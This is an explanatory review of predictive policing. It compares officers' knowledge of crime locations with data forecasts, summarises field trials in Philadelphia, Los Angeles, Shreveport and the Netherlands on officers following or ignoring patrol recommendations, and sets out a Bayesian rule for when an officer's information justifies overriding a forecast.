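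The discussions at the three stations explain the rest of the table fairly well. Officers went to burglaries, met upset victims and heard about burglaries at briefings. Victims of car crime mostly phoned a crime desk to get a number for their insurance claim, and patrol officers rarely saw the scene. Officers described vehicle crime as "all over the ground", although the maps showed clear clusters. A sergeant said that after a night with 20 car crimes and two burglaries, people remember the burglaries. None of the stations displayed crime on a map.

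Officers can lose local knowledge when a force reorganises its work. Nottinghamshire police began sending specialist officers to take burglary reports. This improved the service to victims, but one inspector complained that patrol officers had lost their knowledge of where burglaries were happening. Departments that now take more reports by phone or online may also be reducing what their officers know, however experienced those officers are.

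People can also rely on a vivid story instead of knowledge of an area. Macbeth describes a repeat of the Nottinghamshire exercise in London with police and council staff who worked on crime reduction. None of them identified the main robbery hot spot, and they marked one place because a member of the group had been a victim there and had told the others. Knowing a city well doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. In a Philadelphia study that Macbeth also reviews, people who were better at placing landmarks on a map were no better at judging which parts of the city were safe.

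Recent crime patterns are harder for officers to know than long-term ones. McLaughlin, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Police Perceptions of the Long- and Short-Term Spatial Distribution of Residential Burglary*, interviewed 38 senior officers and support staff in three British police areas. The interviewees had a fairly accurate idea of where burglaries had happened over the past year, but were less accurate about the past two weeks. This matters for prediction boxes because aftershock models add that recent information to the long-term pattern. Officers probably know if a row of shops has had a lot of crime for years, but they are less likely to have heard about two burglaries this week on a normally quiet street, unless they took one of the reports.

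Officers who patrol the same area do not always agree about its problems. Bichler and Gaines (2005), in *Examination of Police Officers' Insights Into Problem Identification and Problem Solving*, divided all 200 officers of a medium-sized department into small groups and asked each group to list the problems in its patrol area. Groups from the same district gave inconsistent lists, though each could say precisely where its problems were. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences in what officers see on day and night shifts. Still, the precision of an officer's account does not prove that it is accurate, and whether a recommendation is overridden may depend on who is working.

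Officers may patrol hot spots that they don't name when asked. In *Crime concentration in Perth CBD*, Oatley, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked 79 officers in the Australian city to predict where hot spots would occur in the near future, compared their answers with hot spots from the previous 24 months of crime data, and tracked their patrols by GPS. Officers regularly went both to the places they had named and to the hot spots in the data. But a city centre is compact, so officers can pass through most of it in a shift without much judgement. Oatley and colleagues concluded that officers needed mapping tools.

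### When to trust an intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over expert intuition. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement, and Klein for research on firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, the expert must have long practice with those cues, and feedback must be quick and clear enough to show when the expert is wrong.

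Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet all three conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first, because any reliable public clue to a share's future would already have changed its price.

Crime locations follow a fairly regular pattern, which helps officers judge where crime will occur. In Northern Ireland, a street's combined total of crime and antisocial behaviour in one year had a correlation of around 0.8 with its total the next year. Officers' limited practice at making these judgements is a bigger problem. An officer who works 40 hours a week is absent for the other 128, and even on shift attends only some of the incidents that happen.

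Feedback is an even bigger problem. A quiet patrol is a poor test of both officers' hunches and forecasts. If a crime happens somewhere else, the officer may not hear about it, and will almost never learn whether parking there for 15 minutes would have stopped it.

Sometimes feedback misleads officers about how accurate their suspicions are. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. An officer who suspects a corner, spends time there and searches people will find some offences. These seem to confirm the suspicion, even if the same number of searches on another corner would have found just as many.

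Formulas have an advantage under these conditions because they use weak clues more consistently than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The aftershock model also predicted crime more accurately than crime analysts in Kent and Los Angeles, who had far more time and data than a patrol officer does.

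### Knowing what to do on arrival

Handling a situation comes much closer to meeting the three conditions. An officer who speaks quietly to a drunk man outside a bar can see within seconds whether he is calming down. Angry people show fairly reliable signs before they hit someone, and patrol officers meet many of them. Sutherland and Mueller-Johnson compare this with an experienced firefighter's sense that a building is about to collapse. They argue that data analysis can identify hot spots, while officers' experience is better suited to deciding what to do there. Macbeth and Ariel reach much the same conclusion.

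Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern fractionated expertise, and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and poor at sensing fraud. The pattern also helps to explain overconfidence. Officers who are right about people every day have good reason to trust their instincts, but they cannot tell from the feeling alone when an instinct is unreliable. A feeling that the next street will have trouble may be as strong as a feeling that a man is about to throw a punch.

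However, the case for officers' skill at the scene rests mostly on arguments from psychology. None of these studies measured how well officers handled situations, and there are some reasons to doubt their skill. The officers in Bichler and Gaines's groups most often proposed more patrol and more citations for local problems, a rather narrow range of responses for people with special insight into those problems. In Perth, officers stayed in hot spots for only a few minutes, although Oatley and colleagues say the best evidence favours about 15.

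Officers also get incomplete feedback at the scene. An officer learns straight away that a shouting match has ended, but not whether the couple started again an hour later. Impressions of a place can also affect impressions of the people in it. Gaston, Brunson and Ayeni (2023) examine this problem for drug enforcement in *Suspicious places make people suspicious*.

Officers' actions in a predicted area matter at least as much as the choice of area. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe described predictive policing as a forecast plus a police response, and considered the response more essential. An officer may be right to reject advice on how to police a street but still be a poor judge of whether to patrol it.

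### Crime missing from the records

All the accuracy scores depend on police records, and some places have more crime than the records show. In *Where's the Crime?*, Porter, Curtis and colleagues (2020) interviewed 35 people who knew a neighbourhood well, including police officers, residents and ex-offenders. They recorded video and location data with the interviews so they could map each remark. All three groups identified a corner store as a hot spot, but it did not stand out in calls to the police.

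The store was relatively isolated, few of the houses around it were occupied, and the people interviewed avoided it, so hardly anyone was nearby to phone the police. In the Cambridgeshire test, an officer who named a street like this would have lost a mark. The agreement between the three groups makes it more believable that the store had a real problem, since ex-offenders and police have different reasons to notice it. But the groups may also have agreed because a bad reputation had spread through the whole neighbourhood.

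Reporting varies between neighbourhoods as well. Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most* argues that residents of a neighbourhood with many homicides and few recorded robberies have probably given up reporting robberies. Macbeth suggests that people in Northern Ireland who reject the legitimacy of the police may not report crime to them. Some of the Waymarkers that looked misplaced may have covered streets where crime went unreported.

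Under-reporting can explain why officers mark a street that looks quiet in the records, but not why they leave out one with many recorded crimes. Officers in Northern Ireland could draw as many Waymarkers as they liked and still missed 164 hot segments. Officers in Nottinghamshire thought car crime was everywhere, but hundreds of reports showed that it wasn't. Unreported crime would have to be distributed very oddly for them to be right.

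The Cambridgeshire comparison also unfairly favoured the records, because a list taken from three years of records will always score ten out of ten against those same records. In a fair test, both the officers and the analysts would have predicted the next year's worst streets. The analysts would probably still have done better on total crime, since busy streets tend to stay busy, but without a perfect score. Old records might have helped them very little in predicting burglary on individual streets.

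### Recalling a ranking and spotting an error

Sutherland and Mueller-Johnson asked officers to name ten streets, which meant comparing every street in the area over three years from memory. Officers on patrol rarely have to do this. An officer who receives a patrol recommendation considers one place for one evening, and may need only one fact, such as that the bar has closed or that the council has fenced off the alley. An officer who scored two out of ten in Cambridgeshire could be entirely reliable about facts like these, but none of the studies tested this.

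There is some reason to think that officers would be good at noticing when something in their area is unusual. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that something does not fit a familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and give the example of doctors who realise that a case matches no diagnosis they know. An officer who has driven past the same car park for three years should notice when it is empty on a Saturday night, because the cue is visible and the officer has seen many ordinary Saturdays to compare it with.

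An officer who sees that the car park is empty learns only that the box may be a poor choice. The officer still has to decide where to go instead, and picking the riskiest of the remaining streets is much closer to the task that officers in Cambridgeshire found difficult.

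## Which recommendations officers follow and which they ignore

Whether officers follow a patrol recommendation depends partly on whether they believe it, but also on how busy the shift is, what their colleagues expect and what their supervisors count. The fullest evidence comes from Philadelphia, where researchers ran a randomised trial and rode in the patrol cars.

### Four ways of using the same boxes

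Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 Philadelphia police districts into four groups of five in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. For every eight-hour shift, the HunchLab software chose three 500-foot boxes in each district. Officers in the control districts could not see the boxes and worked as usual. In the awareness districts, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and were told to pay attention to them when they could. The other two groups had the same briefing plus a dedicated car, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Its crew had to stay in the three boxes as much as possible and did not take calls from elsewhere.

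The first phase covered property crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. for three months in summer 2015. The second phase began in November after a new random draw and covered violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., also for three months. The table compares crime in the predicted areas with crime in the control districts.

| Condition | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 11% higher | 56% higher |
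| Dedicated marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Dedicated unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 31 per cent reduction is the trial's best-known result, but the plausible range around it runs from 73 per cent lower to 78 per cent higher. The abstract describes the benefits as substantial and omits the significance test, although the discussion calls the evidence modest. The counts were very small. The five control districts together had 68 property crimes in the predicted areas over the whole property phase, and 24 violent crimes over the violent phase.

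The awareness districts are the closest to how most departments use such software, because officers there decided for themselves whether to visit the recommended boxes. Crime did not fall, which could mean that officers rarely went or that their visits made no difference. Nobody knows how often they went, because Philadelphia's police cars had no location tracking at the time and the researchers rode only with the dedicated cars.

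### Half a shift in the boxes

More is known about the dedicated crews, because observers joined them on 101 shifts and noted the car's main activity every 15 minutes. At least half of the observed cars were working in the predicted areas for only about 3.5 hours of the eight-hour day shift and 3.75 hours of the evening shift. Day crews tended to reach the areas early, while evening crews patrolled them more heavily later.

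These crews had no other main task and rode with a researcher in the back seat, which probably made them more diligent than usual. Some of the lost time had ordinary causes. Cars sometimes broke down, and when a crew made an arrest, the district could not always spare anyone to replace them.

The boxes were also too small to stay in. Each was little bigger than a city block, and many of the streets were one-way, so a crew had to leave the box and drive round to get back into it. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore counted crime in the surrounding squares as well. Logging only the minutes spent inside the box would have understated the compliance of a crew that was circling it.

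### Complaints about timing and place

In their separate study of the ride-alongs, Ratcliffe and colleagues report that officers criticized the boxes both for moving and for not moving. One officer complained that the software had dropped an area before a homicide there and had added another only after a robbery. Two officers on an evening shift objected that much the same boxes had come up three nights in a row and nothing had happened in them. They also complained that a box had not moved after a homicide a block outside it.

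Officers would have had such complaints about almost any forecast. In the control districts, 86 per cent of violent crimes during the evening phase happened outside the predicted areas, so most of the serious incidents officers heard about would have looked like misses. Quiet nights in a box are also weak evidence against a forecast, because even when the forecast is correct, such a small area usually has no crime on a given shift. The researchers did not check officers' memory of where the boxes had been against the software's records.

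The experiment's design may have caused some of the bad placements. HunchLab had to produce exactly three boxes in every district, regardless of how much crime the district had. The two evening officers thought that two of their boxes, near main roads and shops, made sense, but that the third, in a quiet corner, was pointless. It may have been there only because the trial required a third box.

The trial's version of HunchLab also included a small random element so that the same boxes would not come up for days on end. The developers had heard from another city that officers got bored with returning to the same place, so they gave up a little accuracy to make officers more willing to go. An officer in Philadelphia who doubted that a sensible box should have disappeared may have been right, because a box could disappear without any change in the risk there.

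Other officers objected to the whole idea of predicting crime by computer. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life", and supervisors asked researchers whether they really thought a computer could predict anything. Several wanted the department to ask street officers where the boxes should go. That would have relied heavily on officers' knowledge of crime locations, which has tested poorly at the scale of single streets.

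Distrust of the data cannot fully explain why officers disliked the prediction boxes, because the same department had for years accepted crime maps based on the same crime records. One supervisor even invited the research team to look at the district's maps "to see where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers can decide for themselves what a map of past crime means, but with a prediction box that decision has already been made. They also point out that the maps did not come with a change in working practice.

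### Calls and colleagues

The angriest complaints were about being unable to answer calls and had little to do with where the boxes were. Patrol officers feel a strong duty to take their share of calls and to reach a colleague in trouble quickly. A crew confined to three city blocks could hear the radio but believed it could not respond. One observer described officers who became angrier with every call they could not take. One officer, with ten jobs still waiting, said sarcastically that he was really going to patrol the boxes.

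Part of this was a misunderstanding, because many of the dedicated crews did not realise early in the trial that they were allowed to back up other officers who asked for help. But the workload problem was real, because the department supplied no extra cars. Each dedicated car left one fewer to answer calls in a district already short of cars. A supervisor struggling to find a car and crew for the boxes said headquarters had promised cars and overtime, but neither had arrived.

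Leaving a box to take a call is usually non-compliance rather than an override, and a more accurate model would not prevent it. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that larger boxes might help, because they would contain more crime and more of the calls officers feel obliged to answer. They did not test this, and a larger box would be a less precise recommendation.

Some officers came to like the assignment. One, who had worked in her district for several years, was surprised by how many streets in the boxes she had never patrolled before. Others said they had talked to residents much more than usual and picked up useful information. Crews had time for this because so little crime happened in the boxes. These officers gained local knowledge by following recommendations, including some to places they probably would not have chosen themselves.

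The ride-alongs show the range of officers' reasons better than they show how common each reason was. Observers spoke to the crews they happened to join, visited some districts more than others, and recorded what officers said in front of a researcher. The department had also taken part in several earlier experiments, and some of its senior officers were already tired of research when this one began.

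### Thirty seconds in a box

In Los Angeles, officers were supposed to visit PredPol boxes in their uncommitted time, and GPS devices in their cars recorded the visits. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) breaks down the 24,247 visits logged in January 2019.

| Length of visit | Number of visits | Share |
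|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than an hour | 195 | 1% |

About 74 per cent of the visits lasted less than a minute. A "visit" only means that the system logged a police vehicle inside a box. The car might have been on its way to a call, and the driver might not have known that the box existed. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car crosses a 150-metre box in about 14 seconds. Most of these short visits were probably police cars passing through, as the inspector general also thought, rather than officers making token visits.

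The long visits are also hard to interpret. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police facility, as did the box with the second-highest total time. These two locations accounted for 30 per cent of all visits longer than an hour. Five visits supposedly lasted more than ten hours, but according to their own logs, the officers were elsewhere, answering calls or carrying out enforcement. The inspector general could not explain the discrepancy.

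The data give a rough upper limit on how often officers stopped in a box on purpose. There were 1,977 visits of more than five minutes in the month, or about three per day in each of the department's 21 areas, including radio calls and cars parked at police stations. Visits that officers made because of the forecast must have been rarer, unless many of them lasted five minutes or less. Two-thirds of the boxes in the data had ten visits or fewer all month, and that count leaves out boxes that no car entered.

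These visits averaged just over three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the earlier Los Angeles field trial. Officers may have lost interest after the trial, but a change in how visits were timed probably also contributed to the difference. Before the cars had GPS devices, the department relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived at a box and another when they left. An officer who forgot the second code would appear to have stayed for hours.

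The department still had both kinds of record in 2018, and they differed greatly. For the Devonshire area, the system that relied on officers' codes showed 3,877 hours in the boxes, while the GPS-based system showed 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 hours and 373 hours. Given these gaps, a commander could not safely conclude from the officers' codes that officers in Devonshire were following the recommendations enthusiastically or that those in Harbor were ignoring them.

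### When the overtime ran down

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, forecast property crime for squares 400 feet (120 metres) a side and paid officers overtime to patrol the riskier ones in three districts, so calls for service should have been less of an obstacle. Three control districts also used overtime patrols, but sent them to clusters of recent crime. RAND's evaluation, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), found no significant difference in overall property crime between the two groups.

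The plan depended on commanders meeting each month to agree on what to do in the predicted squares. The meetings never took place, and the two commands with predicted squares chose different approaches. The first, which covered two districts, used two-officer cars that did not take routine calls. Crews stopped people for minor offences, asked about local burglaries and thefts, and passed any leads straight to a detective. The second used one-officer cars that also answered calls, and focused on drugs and truancy because its commander believed they caused the district's crime.

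Officers in both commands went to predicted squares, so a location log would have shown them all following the forecast, but they did quite different work once they arrived. In the first command, the lieutenant or a crime analyst also chose which squares to visit. They considered recent incidents as well as the forecast, and avoided squares that officers had just patrolled. So they had made much of the choice between recommendations before a crew set off.

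Officers also spent less time on the programme as it went on, with the total falling from about 1,200 hours a month between June and August 2012 to about 400 a month between September and December. In the first command, holidays, illness and injuries left too few people. In the second, officers could earn overtime on jobs they preferred, and too few cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer. Some officers there also felt they were doing badly on measures such as arrests, and that driving to another hot spot to ask questions wasted time and fuel.

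The first command had changed its measure of success from the number of arrests to arrests for serious crimes or of people with serious records, but the second apparently had not. An officer whose supervisor counts arrests has good reason to avoid a quiet square, even if the forecast is right and patrolling there prevents a burglary.

In the first four months, property crime in the first command's two districts was 35 per cent lower than in their control districts, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared later, when fewer officers were patrolling. The patrols may therefore have worked while officers kept them up, although patrol hours had already collapsed by the fourth month. RAND could not determine whether the tactics, the hours or something else caused the drop in crime. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial, says researchers cannot credit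 or blame a programme for its results when a department has not carried it out as designed.

### Drifting off the beat

Officers who have to stay in a small area for months can drift out of it, as they did in a 2009 foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia that did not use prediction software. The department assigned pairs of newly qualified officers to 60 small beats in violent-crime hot spots and told them not to leave. Violent crime fell by 23 per cent compared with similar areas that had no foot patrol. The beats averaged about 2 kilometres of street, but the officers gradually spread out and ended up covering about 9 kilometres more.

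In *Explaining Dosage Diffusion During Hot Spot Patrols*, Sorg, Wood and colleagues analysed where these officers made stops on their own initiative. They divided the experiment into seven periods and counted the stops in a zone of about two blocks around each beat. Their model estimates that these stops increased by about 46.5 per cent from one period to the next, although another term in the model means that growth did not continue at that rate. Officers made more stops outside their beats when the beats were smaller, had less crime inside them, or had more crime just beyond them.

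In group discussions, officers gave three reasons for leaving their assigned patrol areas. Some were bored because they believed their patrols had driven crime away and left them with nothing to do for eight hours. Others thought offenders had moved round the corner and wanted to follow them. Some needed stops and arrests to show their supervisors and colleagues that they were working.

The second reason is a judgement about where crime was, so acting on it overrides the assignment. The judgement was partly correct, since some crime had moved to nearby streets, but the amount was smaller than the reduction inside the beats. Officers who followed the offenders risked losing that larger reduction. Boredom and the need for recorded activity are different because they would draw officers away from a beat even if it was still the best place for them.

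Sorg and colleagues compare the officers to foraging animals, which leave a patch once food there becomes scarce. The comparison fits the pattern over time quite well. It also suggests a problem with preventive patrol, which leaves officers with less to do the better it works. Prediction boxes are even smaller and quieter than the foot beats were. But most departments only ask officers to drop into a box between calls, so they should get less bored than officers who spend a whole shift in one place. Sorg and colleagues recommend short assignments that rotate at random between hot spots.

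### Recommendations that analysts had already edited

Dutch patrol officers appeared much more willing to accept CAS's output, but they usually saw a version that intelligence officers had edited. The raw map could show entire districts covered in hot spots, and it sometimes predicted thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed. Intelligence officers picked a few areas and times, added information from other police databases, and put the result on a single slide for the briefing.

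Dutch intelligence officers did not always pick the areas with the highest risk. During a shift that a researcher observed in November 2017, an intelligence officer had to choose between two burglary hot spots that came up regularly and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the usual places and take new ones more seriously. HunchLab's developers had dealt with the same problem by adding a random element to their system. The Dutch patrol officers had no way of knowing that the hot spots had been chosen to keep them from getting bored.

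The slide could also include suspects. In June 2018, CAS predicted a high level of nuisance in one area, and an intelligence officer searched the databases and added a man who might be connected with it. At the briefing, several officers said he was a much more serious criminal and it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. They dropped the objection after the commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

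These officers had relevant local knowledge and gave way, but the name they deferred to came from a colleague's database search. CAS had predicted only the nuisance. Rank also played a part, since the commander ended the argument. Other officers described a more general trust in the system. One said he assumed that the people who understood the predictions had thought them through. He also considered a neighbourhood officer's priorities subjective compared with the data.

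Presentation may partly explain the contrast with Philadelphia. Dutch officers received a short list from a colleague, with reasons and sometimes a name to look for, whereas Philadelphia officers received three map squares with no explanation and were no longer free to take calls. The Dutch evidence also comes mostly from briefings and interviews, where agreeing with a recommendation takes little effort. Nobody measured how long the cars later spent in the recommended areas.

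Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, studied UK police organisations that were designing and trying out predictive software. Many officers understood the software's limits in detail, particularly errors and biases in its input data. This made them sceptical, and a few were reluctant to use the predictions as instructed. Sandhu and Fussey conclude that such software does not remove officers' discretion, because officers still decide how far to trust it.

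The British officers doubted the quality of the data, while officers in Philadelphia mostly complained about missed crimes, missed calls and the idea of prediction itself. People who help to design or test a system probably learn more about its inputs than a patrol officer who gets a printed map. Scepticism about the data is also less useful on patrol, because an officer who knows that burglary reports are incomplete still does not know whether tonight's box is ranked too high or too low.

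### The escape-route experiment

Field studies rarely show what officers would have done without the recommendation, so it is hard to tell whether the advice changed their minds. An experiment can vary the advice and hold everything else constant. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen ran one with 124 Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive system. The officers had to decide where to intercept a fleeing suspect, and the system recommended a location based on a predicted escape route. The recommendation either matched or contradicted the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation.

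Officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched their own judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust. The researchers concluded that officers do not follow such systems blindly, which could help them catch faulty recommendations. But even a fair or accurate system will not correct the mistakes of an officer who accepts only advice they already agree with.

Choosing where to intercept a fleeing suspect is very different from deciding whether to follow a patrol recommendation. During a pursuit the officer must choose at once, and in a real one the result would be clear within minutes. A patrol recommendation covers a whole shift, competes with calls and other duties, and gives officers almost no feedback. The experiment also left out most of the obstacles that mattered in Philadelphia and Shreveport. Participants had no colleague waiting for backup, and they did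 not have to sit on an empty street for an hour if they chose the recommended location.

Officers in Philadelphia had complained that they could not see how the software worked, but a 2025 study from Delft University of Technology, by Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that better explanations would help. They gave retired police officers and members of the public a predictive policing task with written explanations, visual ones or a mixture of the two. The mixture increased the retired officers' stated trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the formats helped people to trust the system when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong.

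Retired officers have the experience of serving ones but not the pressures of a shift, so the study is better evidence about judgement than about compliance. It also suggests that departments should be careful about using officers' satisfaction to assess an explanation. An explanation that makes recommendations more persuasive will do so for bad ones too, unless it helps the officer tell them from good ones. A note that a box is there because of two burglaries this week might help, since the officer could know that police have already arrested the burglar. Neither experiment tested such explanations for patrol boxes.

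### Automation bias or confirmation bias?

Automation bias and confirmation bias lead to opposite mistakes when a recommendation contradicts what an officer thinks. An officer with automation bias follows the recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, while one with confirmation bias rejects it because it doesn't match what they already believe.

The evidence on choosing an escape route favours confirmation bias as the explanation, but trusting advice more when it agrees with you is often reasonable. Suppose there are two possible routes, and the officer and the system each pick the right one 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They are then right 84 per cent of the time when they agree, and each is right half the time when they disagree. The officer should therefore have more confidence in advice that matches their own choice, and could reasonably pick either route when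 it does not.

Following the system only when it matches the officer's own judgement becomes a harmful bias when the system is more accurate than the officer. If the officer is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent, the system is right in 73 per cent of their disagreements. An officer who follows it only when they agree will be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as without the system. Officers in the Dutch experiment tended to do this, but that pattern alone does not show how much accuracy they lost.

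Patrol officers show little sign of automation bias toward patrol boxes. Philadelphia crews constantly disputed the boxes, and even dedicated crews spent much of the shift outside them. In Los Angeles, long visits to the boxes were rare. Confirmation bias is plausible, since the two evening officers in Philadelphia accepted the boxes near shops and main roads and rejected the one in a quiet corner. But a few remarks made in a patrol car are weak evidence, and the officers may have been right about the corner. Calls, staffing, boredom and how supervisors measured work seem to explain more of the missed patrols than either bias.

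The Dutch briefings are the best evidence for something like automation bias. Officers there accepted information that contradicted what they knew, partly because they thought a complex system had produced it. But they were in front of a commander, deciding what to believe about an area and its suspects, and had not yet had to give up any patrol time. They might have behaved differently alone in a car with calls coming in. To find out, researchers would have to ask officers where they planned to patrol before showing them the recommended box, and then track where they went.

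## When an officer's information should outweigh the forecast

An officer who disagrees with a patrol recommendation may be relying on a general sense of where crime happens, which is a poor guide to single streets, or on a particular fact about tonight. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how strong that fact must be before crime is more likely elsewhere than in the recommended area. Officers may also have reasons to leave the area that are unrelated to prediction, and the theorem doesn't apply to those.

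### The override rule

A target crime is one the forecast covers, such as burglary. Suppose the model gives box A a 4 per cent chance of a target crime during the shift and box B a 1 per cent chance, so the software recommends A. On the way there, the officer passes B and sees that somebody has smashed the lights over a row of garages.

Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a crime at B after the officer has seen this cue:

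$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E)}$$

C is a target crime at B, E is the cue, and the vertical bar means "given". P(E | C) is therefore the chance of seeing the cue on an evening when a crime follows. The same formula works for evenings with no crime. Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(E), which is hard to estimate:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{no } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{no } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{no } C)}$$

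The last fraction is the odds of a crime before the officer saw the cue. For B, these odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue is before a crime than on an evening without one. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

If smashed lights are six times as likely before a crime as when no crime follows, B's odds rise to 0.0606, which is a 5.7 per cent chance (0.0606 / 1.0606). The officer should then go to B, because A's chance is 4 per cent. If the lights are only three times as likely before a crime, B's chance is 2.9 per cent and the officer should stay with A.

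Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 evenings with a 1 per cent forecast, 100 have a crime and 9,900 do not. If the cue appears on 30 per cent of the evenings with a crime and 5 per cent of those without, the officer will see it on 30 evenings with a crime and 495 without. A crime follows on 30 of those 525 evenings, or 5.7 per cent.

An override improves the prediction when the likelihood ratio of the officer's cue is greater than A's odds divided by B's. A's odds are 4 to 96, or 0.0417, and B's are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, so the break-even ratio is about 4.1. Because crime in a single box is rare, the break-even ratio is always close to the ratio of the two forecasts, which here is four to one.

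With A at 4 per cent, the cue needed depends heavily on how B ranked to begin with:

| Forecast for B | Likelihood ratio needed to prefer B |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 0.5% | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 42 |

An officer needs only a modest cue to choose between two boxes near the top of the list, but needs extraordinary evidence to favor a street that the model rates as very quiet. Officers can't easily tell which case applies, because a printed map of boxes shows no percentages and leaves out the places that just missed the list.

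Officers are also likely to overestimate the likelihood ratio, because it depends partly on how often they see the same thing on evenings without a robbery, which they rarely remember. Suppose a group of young men was standing outside a shop on 60 per cent of the evenings when a robbery followed and on 50 per cent of the evenings when none did. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so seeing the group raises a 1 per cent chance of robbery to only 1.2 per cent.

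Information about A can also change the ranking. A cue that is less common before crimes than on other evenings has a likelihood ratio below one, so seeing it at A lowers A's odds. Without new evidence about B, A's odds would have to fall to less than a quarter of their original value before B overtook A. An officer with evidence about both can divide B's likelihood ratio by A's and compare the result with 4.1. For example, smashed lights at B with a ratio of three would be enough if the officer also knew something that halved the odds at A.

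Even a correct override makes little difference on any one night. Over 1,000 evenings like the one in the first example, about 57 crimes would occur in B and about 40 in A.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The rule works only if the forecast does not already include the cue. Suppose the cue at B was a burglary the night before, again with a likelihood ratio of six. The victim reported it, and the model included it in this morning's calculation, which raised B's forecast from 0.17 to 1 per cent. An officer who hears about the burglary at roll call and multiplies by six again will get 5.7 per cent and drive to B, where the real chance is still 1 per cent, a quarter of the chance at A.

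Often the overlap is only partial. The people who smashed the garage lights may have done it during last week's thefts, which the owners reported. The officer therefore needs a narrower likelihood ratio, which compares only evenings on which the model had the same information, M:

$$L = \frac{P(E \mid C, M)}{P(E \mid \text{no } C, M)}$$

If smashed lights are six times as likely before a crime in general, but only twice as likely among boxes already forecast at 1 per cent, B rises to 2 per cent and A remains the better choice. An officer in a car can't calculate this, but can ask whether the information had reached the police computer before the model ran. In the Los Angeles trial, a burglary reported after the model's early-morning run was new information that evening, while one reported the afternoon before the run was not.

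Bail judges seem to make a similar mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an American city where judges receive a computer-made risk score for each defendant. Among defendants with the same detailed score, judges were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole, although the score already included that status. This extra weight is an error only if the score had already weighted the status properly. The score was a simple points system, so a judge could in principle have improved on it. But when Angelova and colleagues simulated release decisions based on how judges usually weigh the facts in the score, the results were slightly worse than the score's own, though the estimates are imprecise.

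### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, though the formula isn't badly made. It omits broken legs because they are too rare among professors for a statistician to measure their effect on cinema visits.

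A broken leg is a very good reason to override a formula's prediction that a professor will go to see a film. A doctor can confirm the break, and people with a leg in plaster rarely go out to see films, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero. The formula clearly doesn't include the injury, so taking it into account doesn't count it twice. A hunch that the professor seemed tired at lunch has none of these advantages, although it may feel like the same sort of knowledge.

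Meehl did not think that cases like the broken leg justified a general freedom to overrule formulas. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patrol recommendations should be overridden for a decisive reason, such as the council having closed the car park that the officer is sent to. An officer spots 18 of these, but also mistakenly sees such a reason in 10 per cent of the other 980. The officer will then override 116 recommendations and be right about 18, or 16 per cent. Even an officer this good at spotting real exceptions would do harm overall, unless the places chosen in the other 98 cases were nearly as risky as the recommended ones.

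False exceptions are easy to find because officers see so many details on a street. If an officer watches for 20 possible warning signs, and each appears by chance on one ordinary evening in 20, at least one will appear on 64 per cent of ordinary evenings. The officer will remember seeing it but probably won't remember which signs were absent.

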